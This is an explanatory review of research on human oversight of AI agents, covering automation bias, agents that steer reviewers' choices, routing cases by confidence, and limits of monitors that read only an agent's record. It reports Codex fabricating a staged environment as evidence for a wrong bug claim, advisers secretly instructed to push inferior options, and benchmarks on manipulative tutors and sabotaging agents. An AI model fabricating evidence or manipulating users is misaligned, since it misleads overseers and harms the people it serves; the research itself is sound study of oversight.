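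Wang and colleagues also traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate them. Typically, the fault entered 18% of the way through a run and its symptom appeared another two-thirds of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who sees only the final answer therefore misses some of the most useful evidence. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to undo the damage in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

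Supervision demands the most sustained attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a supervisor has to follow the agent's written reasoning, choice of tools, changing plans and exchanges with other components, which often come faster than anyone can read them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this is getting harder.

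Reviewing an agent's work afterwards lets people go at their own pace, if the agent has left a usable record. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), a scientist who hands over a data analysis needs to find out which methods the agent used, which files it accessed and whether the results can be reproduced. But Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. So in practice people will review a sample, and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

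### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may meet the first three conditions and still not want to refuse a bad change.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns part of this into law for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the case, overseers must be able to:

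- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too readily on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it safely.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

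These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Older guidance may therefore be out of date, so anyone who has to comply should check the date in the Act's current consolidated text.

Most of Article 14 concerns causal power and epistemic access. It requires only one thing on self-control, that people remain aware they may over-rely on the system, and it sets no rate at which they must catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks give little attention to whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. An organisation could give its reviewers every ability listed in Article 14 and still not know whether they use them.

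### A coin flip as a test of coupling

It is hard to tell whether the person really decides, because nobody can rerun a decision with the same person holding a different opinion. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin varied the AI's opinion instead in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference a programme made. Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing data on an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The participants then recommended whether to extend the service to every farm or end it.

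Along the way they faced choices on which competent analysts could disagree. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels of productivity, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
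| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly favoured the other option. The participants did not know their agent had an assigned preference.

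On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. That figure overstates the agent's influence, since someone who ignored the agent completely would still agree with a coin flip half the time. The better measure is how much the share choosing a given option changes when the agent's preference changes. Call the options A and B. When the agent favoured A, about 86% of choices were A. When it favoured B, 86% of choices were B, which leaves 14% for A:

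$$P(A \mid \text{agent favours } A) - P(A \mid \text{agent favours } B) \approx 0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72$$

The effect is therefore 72 percentage points. With a fair coin, the effect is twice the agreement rate minus 100 points, so it is zero at 50% agreement and 100 points at 100% agreement.

The same numbers make sense as a count. Suppose the agent's preference settles 72 decisions out of 100. The participant settles the other 28, and the coin happens to match 14 of them by luck. That makes 86 agreements in total, of which only 72 reflect the agent's influence. (This assumes that nobody picks an option just because the agent opposed it.)

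Coupling depends on whether a different human judgement would have led to a different result. Assigning analysts by coin flip tests this indirectly. It makes the two groups alike on average, including in their prior opinions, so any systematic difference in their choices must come from the agent. An effect near zero would mean that people's own views determined the choices, and those views would have made almost no difference if the effect were near 100 points.

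An organisation could run the same test on its own reviewers:

1. Pick a recurring decision with two acceptable options, so that nobody comes to harm under either.
2. Tell staff that such tests take place, but not when.
3. Flip a coin in each case to set which option the AI recommends, and have it make an honest argument.
4. Subtract the share of people who choose option A when the AI opposes it from the share who choose A when the AI favours it.

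The test needs a fair amount of data. If the true effect is close to zero, 400 decisions give a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and 40 decisions give a margin of about 31 points. The margins are wider if the same few people make most of the decisions.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst who accepts the agent's measure, method, sample and weights has settled much of the conclusion before reaching the last question. A manager who approves only the recommendation would be intervening when the least is left to decide.

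### Influence that people do not report

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's position in advance, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Participants who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

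Experts are also unreliable at reporting how other sources influence them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement. Interviewing reviewers about how much they rely on AI is therefore a weak substitute for an experiment.

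Some participants in the Anthropic trial may have reasonably accepted a good argument, so none of this proves that they gave up thinking. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to separate persuasion from going along, but two other results suggest that both occurred. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. KIberblick reports that on 39% of the decisions, however, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. It is hard to call that persuasion when they had no view for the agent to change.

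The agent also spoke first on 77% of the decisions. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal offered. A confident human colleague who always spoke first would probably have had some of the same effect, but a model can influence many more teams. In a check without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Teams that all consult the same model, rather than colleagues with varied opinions, may reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent agreement.

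### What the trial leaves open

The agent brought large benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. All 50 participants had the agent, so the trial's randomisation does not rule out that other differences between the analysts could also explain these results. Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is hard to dismiss. An organisation that removed the agent to make its analysts more independent would probably succeed, but their work would contain many more mistakes.

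The size of the 72-point effect may not carry over to ordinary use. Hidden instructions told the agent to take a side, and an agent without them might present the options more evenly. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Anthropic's researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. IT之家 reports that the effect did not reliably vary with experience, education or trust in AI, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

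In that trial the agent was honest and both options were defensible. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. The 233 participants consulted advisers about purchases or emotional problems. The advisers with the hidden instruction raised the odds that people would prefer the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Users' ratings of helpfulness are therefore poor evidence that an AI adviser is serving their interests.

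### Errors that experts fail to catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

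| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, but experience more than doubled accuracy when they were wrong. An organisation that tested its reviewers only on cases the AI got right would therefore conclude that experience hardly mattered. Even the most experienced readers were nearly 37 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures do not predict how often a clinic would miss a cancer.

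In the mammogram experiment, the AI was good at first and then wrong on scattered cases. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) instead examined whether people notice that a system is breaking down. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell from one block of cases to the next. Half saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise.

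*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results of a study in which 48 physicians worked with an AI that became less reliable. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, then 50%, and in the last block it was always wrong. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. They did not copy the AI blindly, or they would have scored zero in the last block. But the AI's help had begun to make them less accurate, and few of them realised it. Only six volunteered that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

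In the group that answered alone first, unaided accuracy did not decline over the session, so tiredness is unlikely to explain what went wrong. Their confidence in those unaided answers fell anyway, perhaps because they took the growing number of disagreements with the AI as a sign that they were getting worse, when in fact the AI was. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 while its reliability fell from 90% to 0%.

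This was a laboratory task on one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Neely notes that the collapse was also far more abrupt than most real failures. That should have made it easier to spot, so the low detection rate is more worrying than it would be for a gradual decline. Unlike the individual physicians, an organisation can compare thousands of decisions, so it may see that reviewers and the AI are disagreeing more often long before any one reviewer is sure of it.

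Expertise helped in the mammogram study, though not enough. The Transmitter cites another study, of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which computer assistance made the six most skilled readers significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test, but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less of the test as a result. With only 20 participants, this is only a pattern to follow up. If it holds, a company that rewards people for the amount they finish will discourage this kind of checking, which oversight depends on.

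### Loss of skill

Automation bias can affect reviewers whose skills are intact, as it did the physicians, but over longer periods the skills themselves may fade. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators whose machines do the routine work get little practice at it and lose track of what the process is doing, yet they must take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the hardest cases. They become less prepared to take over as the machine improves.

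Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, summarizing it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who used to write code now reads an agent's code. They did not make the design choices, so they have to work out the reasons for them before they can judge the result. In research that Mitchell and colleagues review, experienced developers saved effort by treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and by assuming that code which passed its tests was correct. Beginners may never acquire the skill they would need to oversee agents later.

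There may also be a feedback loop, because developers can use people's approvals of an agent's work to train later models. If reviewers become less careful as they review more work, their approvals will contain more mistakes. As with any fallible rater, training on those approvals can make the next model better at producing work that careless reviewers accept.

The case is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws partly on developers' self-reports and initial findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. That finding is weak evidence about whether the same people could review an agent's work. A study that follows reviewers for months and regularly tests them without AI would settle the question. An organisation can collect the same information by having its reviewers do some cases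 without AI and tracking their accuracy.

Such a practice would also help to preserve the skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it in more general terms, along with rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and building pauses into the software at important decisions. They base these recommendations on research on automation, and do not report a trial in which the measures kept people's oversight of AI agents from declining.

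### Which remedies have evidence

A reviewer who depends on the agent's account can look for evidence elsewhere, but that evidence can also mislead. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the software engineer danluu describes a case in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex claimed to have found the change that introduced a bug. danluu asked it for a video of the software before and after that change. The video was convincing, but when danluu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. The next change Codex named was the right one, and danluu still thinks the exercise saved a lot of time.

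The anecdote shows that asking an agent for more evidence is not the same as getting independent evidence, though one case cannot show how common such fabrications are. A reviewer needs a test that the agent could not have altered, or has to run the software personally. In 72% of failed runs, the record already contradicted the error, which also suggests that a raw log can be more useful than the agent's summary of it. A controlled trial is still needed to show how many more errors people catch when they have this kind of material.

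Independent checks of correctness do not help with a choice between two defensible options, because neither is an error. Turner suggests finding out, before signing an analysis, how its conclusions would change under the alternatives, which suits such choices better. The four analytical decisions in the Anthropic trial allow only 16 combinations, and an agent could run all of them. If the recommendation holds in 15, the agent's preferences matter little, but if it holds in eight, the analyst knows which decisions they should judge for themselves.

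Hearing arguments for both sides directly addresses the trial's findings. Herdagdelen and colleagues, as quoted by KIberblick, attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and participants often did not ask. The researchers therefore suggest that agents give the best argument for each option. They did not test this, and a model with a preference could write one strong argument and one weak one. Debate between AI systems is meant to avoid this by having a separate system argue each side.

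Having people state a view before they see the AI's answer is the remedy that has been tested most directly, and it failed. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time in the final block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first. With 24 people in each group, this is better evidence against a large benefit than for harm. The Anthropic trial supports this result, since people who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

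Recording a first view is still worth doing as a measurement, even if it does little to protect the person who writes it down. It shows what the person thought without the AI, so an organisation can count how often people change their minds and check whether the changes are improvements. If a reviewer abandons right answers as readily as wrong ones, the second look isn't helping.

Neely proposes another measurement, in which organisations insert known errors into the work that reviewers see and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, most of which people missed, shows that this method can expose a weak check that would not have shown up in the ordinary records. Neither Neely nor Anthropic's test provides evidence that planting errors makes reviewers more attentive.

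Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the ones the AI really makes, including defects that the tests miss, and somebody must remove every one before the work takes effect. Planting far more errors than normally occur may make people unusually watchful, so the test would overstate how many errors they normally catch. The sample also has to be large enough. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. With 50 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

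Planted errors suit tasks with a right answer, such as checking whether a command will delete customer data, while randomised preferences suit judgement calls, where a reviewer can catch every error and still let the AI make all the choices. A team whose work includes both, as most data analysis does, would need both tests.

Clearer instructions to reviewers are the easiest remedy to adopt and have the weakest evidence. When physicians were asked directly about changes in the system, the number who reported a decline rose from six to 18, which suggests that people report more when asked a specific question than when told generally to be vigilant. But they were asked after the experiment, when their answers could no longer affect a diagnosis, and the wording may have led some of them to say yes. Reviewers could at least be asked for something that a careless reviewer cannot supply, such as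 the evidence they checked and the strongest reason to refuse. Most AI products already include instructions to double-check the output, but Mitchell and colleagues object that the tools people would need to do so are almost entirely missing.

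## Choosing which decisions to send to a person

A person who has to approve everything has little attention left for the few cases that need it. Routing, the first of the error-based schemes, is meant to make better use of that attention. A router, which can be a simple rule or another model, chooses whether the AI or a person decides each case.

A reviewer's judgement can change the outcome of a case that the router sends to them. In all other cases, human judgement affects the outcome only through the choice of router and its settings. If the router misses a whole class of errors, even careful reviewers will never see them.

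### When a review is worth its cost

Accepting the AI's answer has an expected cost equal to its error rate times the cost of an error. Sending the case to a person replaces that error rate with the one that remains after review, and adds the cost of the review. Review therefore pays when

$$(\text{AI error rate} - \text{error rate after review}) \times \text{cost of an error} > \text{cost of a review}$$

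Suppose a wrongly settled claim costs an insurer 2,000, a review costs 40, and 3% of claims are still wrong after review. If the AI is wrong on 8% of claims of some type, reviewing one prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, so the review is worth paying for. If the AI is wrong on only 4%, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 2,000 = 20, and the insurer should accept the AI's answer. The break-even point is an AI error rate of 5%.

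The error rate after review is easy to misjudge. It differs from people's error rate when they work alone, because a reviewer who sees the AI's answer may defer to it. It also varies from case to case, and claims that are hard for the AI are often hard for people. If reviewers leave 7% of the difficult claims wrong instead of 3%, reviewing a claim that the AI has an 8% chance of getting wrong saves only 20. If reviewers do worse than the AI, review does harm even when it costs nothing.

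When errors carry a very high penalty, the rule can result in a person reviewing nearly everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested this on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to classify. The penalty was 50 for letting a forbidden action through and 1 for interrupting a person over a safe one. With a small Claude model scoring the risk, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost every action to a person. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio, and a lower one would have favoured fewer interruptions.

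### Confidence scores and what they can tell a router

The rule needs an error rate for each case, and the usual substitute is the AI's own confidence. A developer can prompt the model to rate its confidence, or have it answer the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checking model 50 times per sentence. People rated the sentence instead if no more than 62% of the valid samples agreed on a verdict, a cut-off known as a confidence threshold.

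Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy on average, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A router also needs discrimination, meaning that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right on 77% of cases and attaches 77% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the router choose which cases to send.

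The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Developers can fix poor calibration by comparing past scores with results, so that "90%" becomes "75%" if that is how often such answers were right. But this barely changes the order of the cases, so it can't fix a score that ranks them no better than chance.

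Even a good confidence score can't establish whether a person would do better than the AI, because it contains no information about the person. Learning to defer addresses this by training a router on past cases that include the AI's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer. The router can then learn to leave a case with the AI when the AI's confidence is low but people usually do worse, and to send a case to a person when the AI's confidence is fairly high but people are almost always right.

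To get the extra information, somebody has to supply correct answers for the training cases, which is difficult in the areas where people need help with oversight. Jain and colleagues also point out that standard versions treat people as fixed, whereas reviewers improve with practice and respond to whatever help they get. A router may therefore become less accurate as reviewers change after it is trained.

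### What routing has gained so far

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study is the clearest success. Routing some sentences to people raised accuracy to 89.3%, 1.6 points above the AI alone. The gain came from the 280 of 1,918 sentences (about 15%) on which the AI was least confident, where people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI. The researchers chose the 62% confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to report the result, which slightly inflates it, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

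The gain took a lot of labour, because each human verdict was a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. At the insurer's prices, 5.5 reviews would cost 220 and prevent about 216 in losses, so the router would have lost money despite the gain.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the success on a wider range of work. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents, reasoning puzzles and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times. More than 400 non-experts recruited online also took part, with at least three people answering each question.

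The researchers dropped one source of questions because the AI answered 98.3% of them correctly, which left little room for improvement. One routing rule sent a question to people if the AI's confidence was below a threshold. Another also required the people's confidence to be above a second threshold. A third sent the question only if people were at least as confident as the AI. The researchers set the thresholds using 40% of the remaining questions and tested the rules on the other 952. The table gives results for the two-threshold rule, which tied for the best overall.

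| Task | People (majority vote) | AI | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (finding facts online) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (manipulative tutor) | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
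| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by an agent) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (dishonest assistant) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All 952 test questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three in FACTS Search and one in GPQA Diamond. Routing did not improve the score on Hidden Agenda, the one task where people outscored the AI. The study was far too small to establish an effect of this size, with an estimated chance of about 5% of detecting one.

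People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect router would have added 8.9 points by sending people exactly those questions. The actual router achieved less than a twentieth of that gain.

The AI's confidence failed to identify these questions partly because people were not more accurate than the AI when it was unsure. On the test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and people's majority vote was right 35.2% of the time. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people were clearly more accurate than the AI on such cases. A confidence threshold can't improve accuracy much if it sends people questions that they answer no better than the AI.

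On the deception tasks, the confidence scores barely predicted whether the AI was right. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating them, but AUROC on these tasks stayed around 0.5, the level expected by chance, although it reached 0.81 on a mixture of questions from all eight tasks. In SHADE-Arena, the AI was wrong about 40% of the time and remained confident. This failure matters because catching a deceptive system is one of the main reasons to want a human overseer.

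The errors followed a pattern that the AI's confidence did not reveal. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed attempts to manipulate the user, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. All 12 FACTS Search questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one lookup. A router could in principle use the content of a case instead of the AI's confidence.

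Shi and colleagues tested that idea in a larger follow-up with 3,957 questions, chosen so that both people and the AI would make mistakes. They also gave a useful way to calculate the most that routing could achieve. Let Ω be the share of cases where the person is right and the AI wrong, and *R* the share where the AI is right and the person wrong. Then

$$\text{perfect routing} = \text{AI accuracy} + \Omega$$

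$$\text{largest gain over the better source} = \min(\Omega, R)$$

The smaller of the two shares limits how much a router can gain, because the gain is measured against whichever source is already more accurate. In this study, the AI, Claude Sonnet, was right on 65.3% of questions and people were right on 62.5%. Ω was 12.7% and *R* was 15.5%, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%, which is 12.7 percentage points above the AI alone.

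The actual routers fell far short of this. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence score, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Routing by content caught more of the AI's errors than routing by agreement among its answers, but it also overruled more correct answers. Routers trained on the internal activity of a small open model produced no consistent gain either.

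Their results are nonetheless a good argument for involving people. Human errors overlapped less with the AI's errors than a second AI model's errors did. Perfect routing between a person and a model would have scored 78% to 79% on the test questions, compared with 75% for perfect routing between the two models. Replacing the human reviewer with another model would therefore discard some useful information, though that information helps only if a router can find it.

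Jain and colleagues relate their success to Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people add value more easily when they already outperform the AI. Routing can create that condition by selecting cases where people still do better, but the two later studies show that such cases may be too few or too hard to identify. The raters in those two studies were not experts, so specialists might do better, but a stronger AI would leave them fewer errors to correct.

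Before building a system that sends the AI's least confident cases to people, an organisation can run a small test in which its reviewers and the AI separately answer a few hundred cases with known answers. If the reviewers are no more accurate than the AI on the cases where the AI is least confident, a confidence threshold won't help. Sending people a random sample of the confident cases is also worthwhile, because reviewers would otherwise not see the AI's most confident mistakes.

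### Helping the person who receives a case

Routing a question doesn't improve the answer, so Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, called top-2 assistance, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised the average person's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from questions the AI already got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. People followed the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. After routing, accuracy on the full test set was still 69.3%, so the help made people more accurate but added little to what the AI already supplied.

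In the other method, subtask delegation, the AI divided the question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy on long texts rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but it fell from 50% to 8.3% on graduate-level science and to zero on the deception tasks. In one deception task, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The AI split the case into ten questions about gardening, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The samples were small, with only 12 science questions, but the gardening example shows how a person can answer every part without being asked to judge the main question.

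Shi and colleagues revised both methods and got worse results. On questions the AI got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% after seeing three candidate answers. With the new version of delegation, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They did not assign people to the conditions at random, so some of the difference may be due to who took part. Even so, drops of about 15 points are large, and they occurred on the kind of question for which a router needs the person.

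Jain and colleagues found one kind of help that avoided this problem. Of the parts of the AI's work they showed raters, search results with quoted evidence worked best, as long as the AI's reasoning and verdict stayed hidden. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, this help raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the help and 61.5% without it. Routing these sentences to raters who had this help brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

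In a later round, the evidence no longer helped the raters, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. They had become more practised by then, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing to these raters without any help reached 90.3%, so practice may also explain part of the 91.3%. A team that adopts an assistant should keep testing it against unaided reviewers, because the comparison can change within months.

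People can also do some of the routing themselves if they know where the AI tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that teaching people a model's weak spots made them better at predicting its mistakes, but did not make the people and the model more accurate together. Someone may know not to trust the model on a kind of algebra problem and still be unable to solve it, so a warning is most useful when they can ask somebody else.

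### Sending part of a case

A person can review only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, had AI models score up to 3,408 scientific papers on ten aspects, including originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. To predict a paper's average review score, they then calculated which aspects would be most worth asking a human reviewer about.

Under a simple linear model, the value of asking about one aspect is

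$$\text{value} = (\text{effect on the final score})^2 \times \text{variation the AI cannot predict}$$

This method differs from sending people the decisions on which the AI and reviewers disagree most. If the AI rates every paper's originality one point too high, the disagreement is large, but subtracting a point corrects it without a reviewer's help. If the AI gives every paper the same score for evidence while reviewers' scores vary widely, it is worth asking a reviewer, as long as evidence matters to the final score.

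Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects of a paper predicted its final score almost as well as judgements on all ten. But Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract those judgements from existing reviews, whose writers had considered the whole paper. A reviewer who answers only three questions may still have to read everything, so the time saved could be much less than 70%. Predicting the average reviewer's judgement also doesn't show that the judgement was right.

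### How far apart checks can be on a long task

An agent that works for hours raises the further question of when to send its work to a person. Li and colleagues derive a maximum distance between checks. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, provided that all the steps before it were correct. Then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. If the designer wants this to be no lower than a target τ when the work reaches a check, the longest permissible stretch is

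$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the result is 13 steps. The chance that all 13 are correct is about 51%, and a fourteenth step would bring it down to 49%.

A target of 0.5 is low, since nearly half of all stretches could contain an error when they reach the check. Raising the target to 0.9 shortens the stretch to two steps. Making the agent more reliable lengthens the stretch, to 68 steps at *p* = 0.99 with the original target.

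The formula requires each stretch to start from a correct state, but it does not require errors to be independent. The designer has to define a step, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits, tests and retries, and measure how reliable such steps are on the task at hand. A step counts as correct only if it causes no irreversible harm. If an agent deletes a production database on step four, a check on step 13 comes too late, so irreversible actions need a check beforehand whatever the formula gives.

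Li and colleagues also calculate how risk accumulates over a 100-step task with eight such checks. If each check corrects at least 99% of the faulty stretches it receives, the chance that at least one check misses an error is at most 3.8%. With a single check at the end, under the same assumption, the chance is at most 1.0%. By this calculation, frequent checks look riskier than a single final check because each one is another chance to miss an error.

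That comparison assumes that a person can check 100 steps as reliably as 13, which is doubtful. If the final check caught 96% of faulty work instead of 99%, the bound on its risk would rise to 4.0% and it would lose its advantage. Checking along the way also keeps the agent from building on a mistake for another 80 steps. Human reviewers may fall far short of either figure. If each of the eight checks corrected only half of the faulty stretches, the bound on the risk would be 89%.

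### Errors that the system's record cannot reveal

Confidence scores and logs both come from the system under supervision. Li and colleagues prove that such a record is sometimes not enough. They compare two runs that leave the same record, although the system kept to its goal in one and departed from it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record.

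An invented reference in a scientific paper, for example, can have plausible authors, a title, a journal and a year. Nobody can tell it from a real one by reading the paper, but a search of the literature immediately shows whether it exists. The overseer therefore needs information from outside the record, though a program could run the search. This means some claims should be sent for an outside check because of what they are about, even if the AI is highly confident in them.

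The proof shows that such errors can exist but not that they are common. In most of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Many failures therefore require better reading of the existing record, for example by an independent judge that looks for evidence the agent ignored. An organisation also needs outside checks, but they do not replace reading the logs.

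### How much review people can do

Every calculation so far has assumed that reviewers don't tire. Turan's paper includes a simple model in which they do. In this model, a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. After a certain number of reviews, which Turan calls the reviewer's capacity, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Sending more actions to the reviewer stops the AI from approving dangerous ones by itself, but it also uses up the reviewer's attention.

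| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, more human review makes the system less safe past a certain point. This result did not come from studying people, and Turan is clear that it follows directly from the assumption about how reviewers tire. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on 125 hard cases and a weak risk score. Even so, the safest policy sent roughly two-thirds of actions to a person, so the model doesn't support leaving most decisions to the AI.

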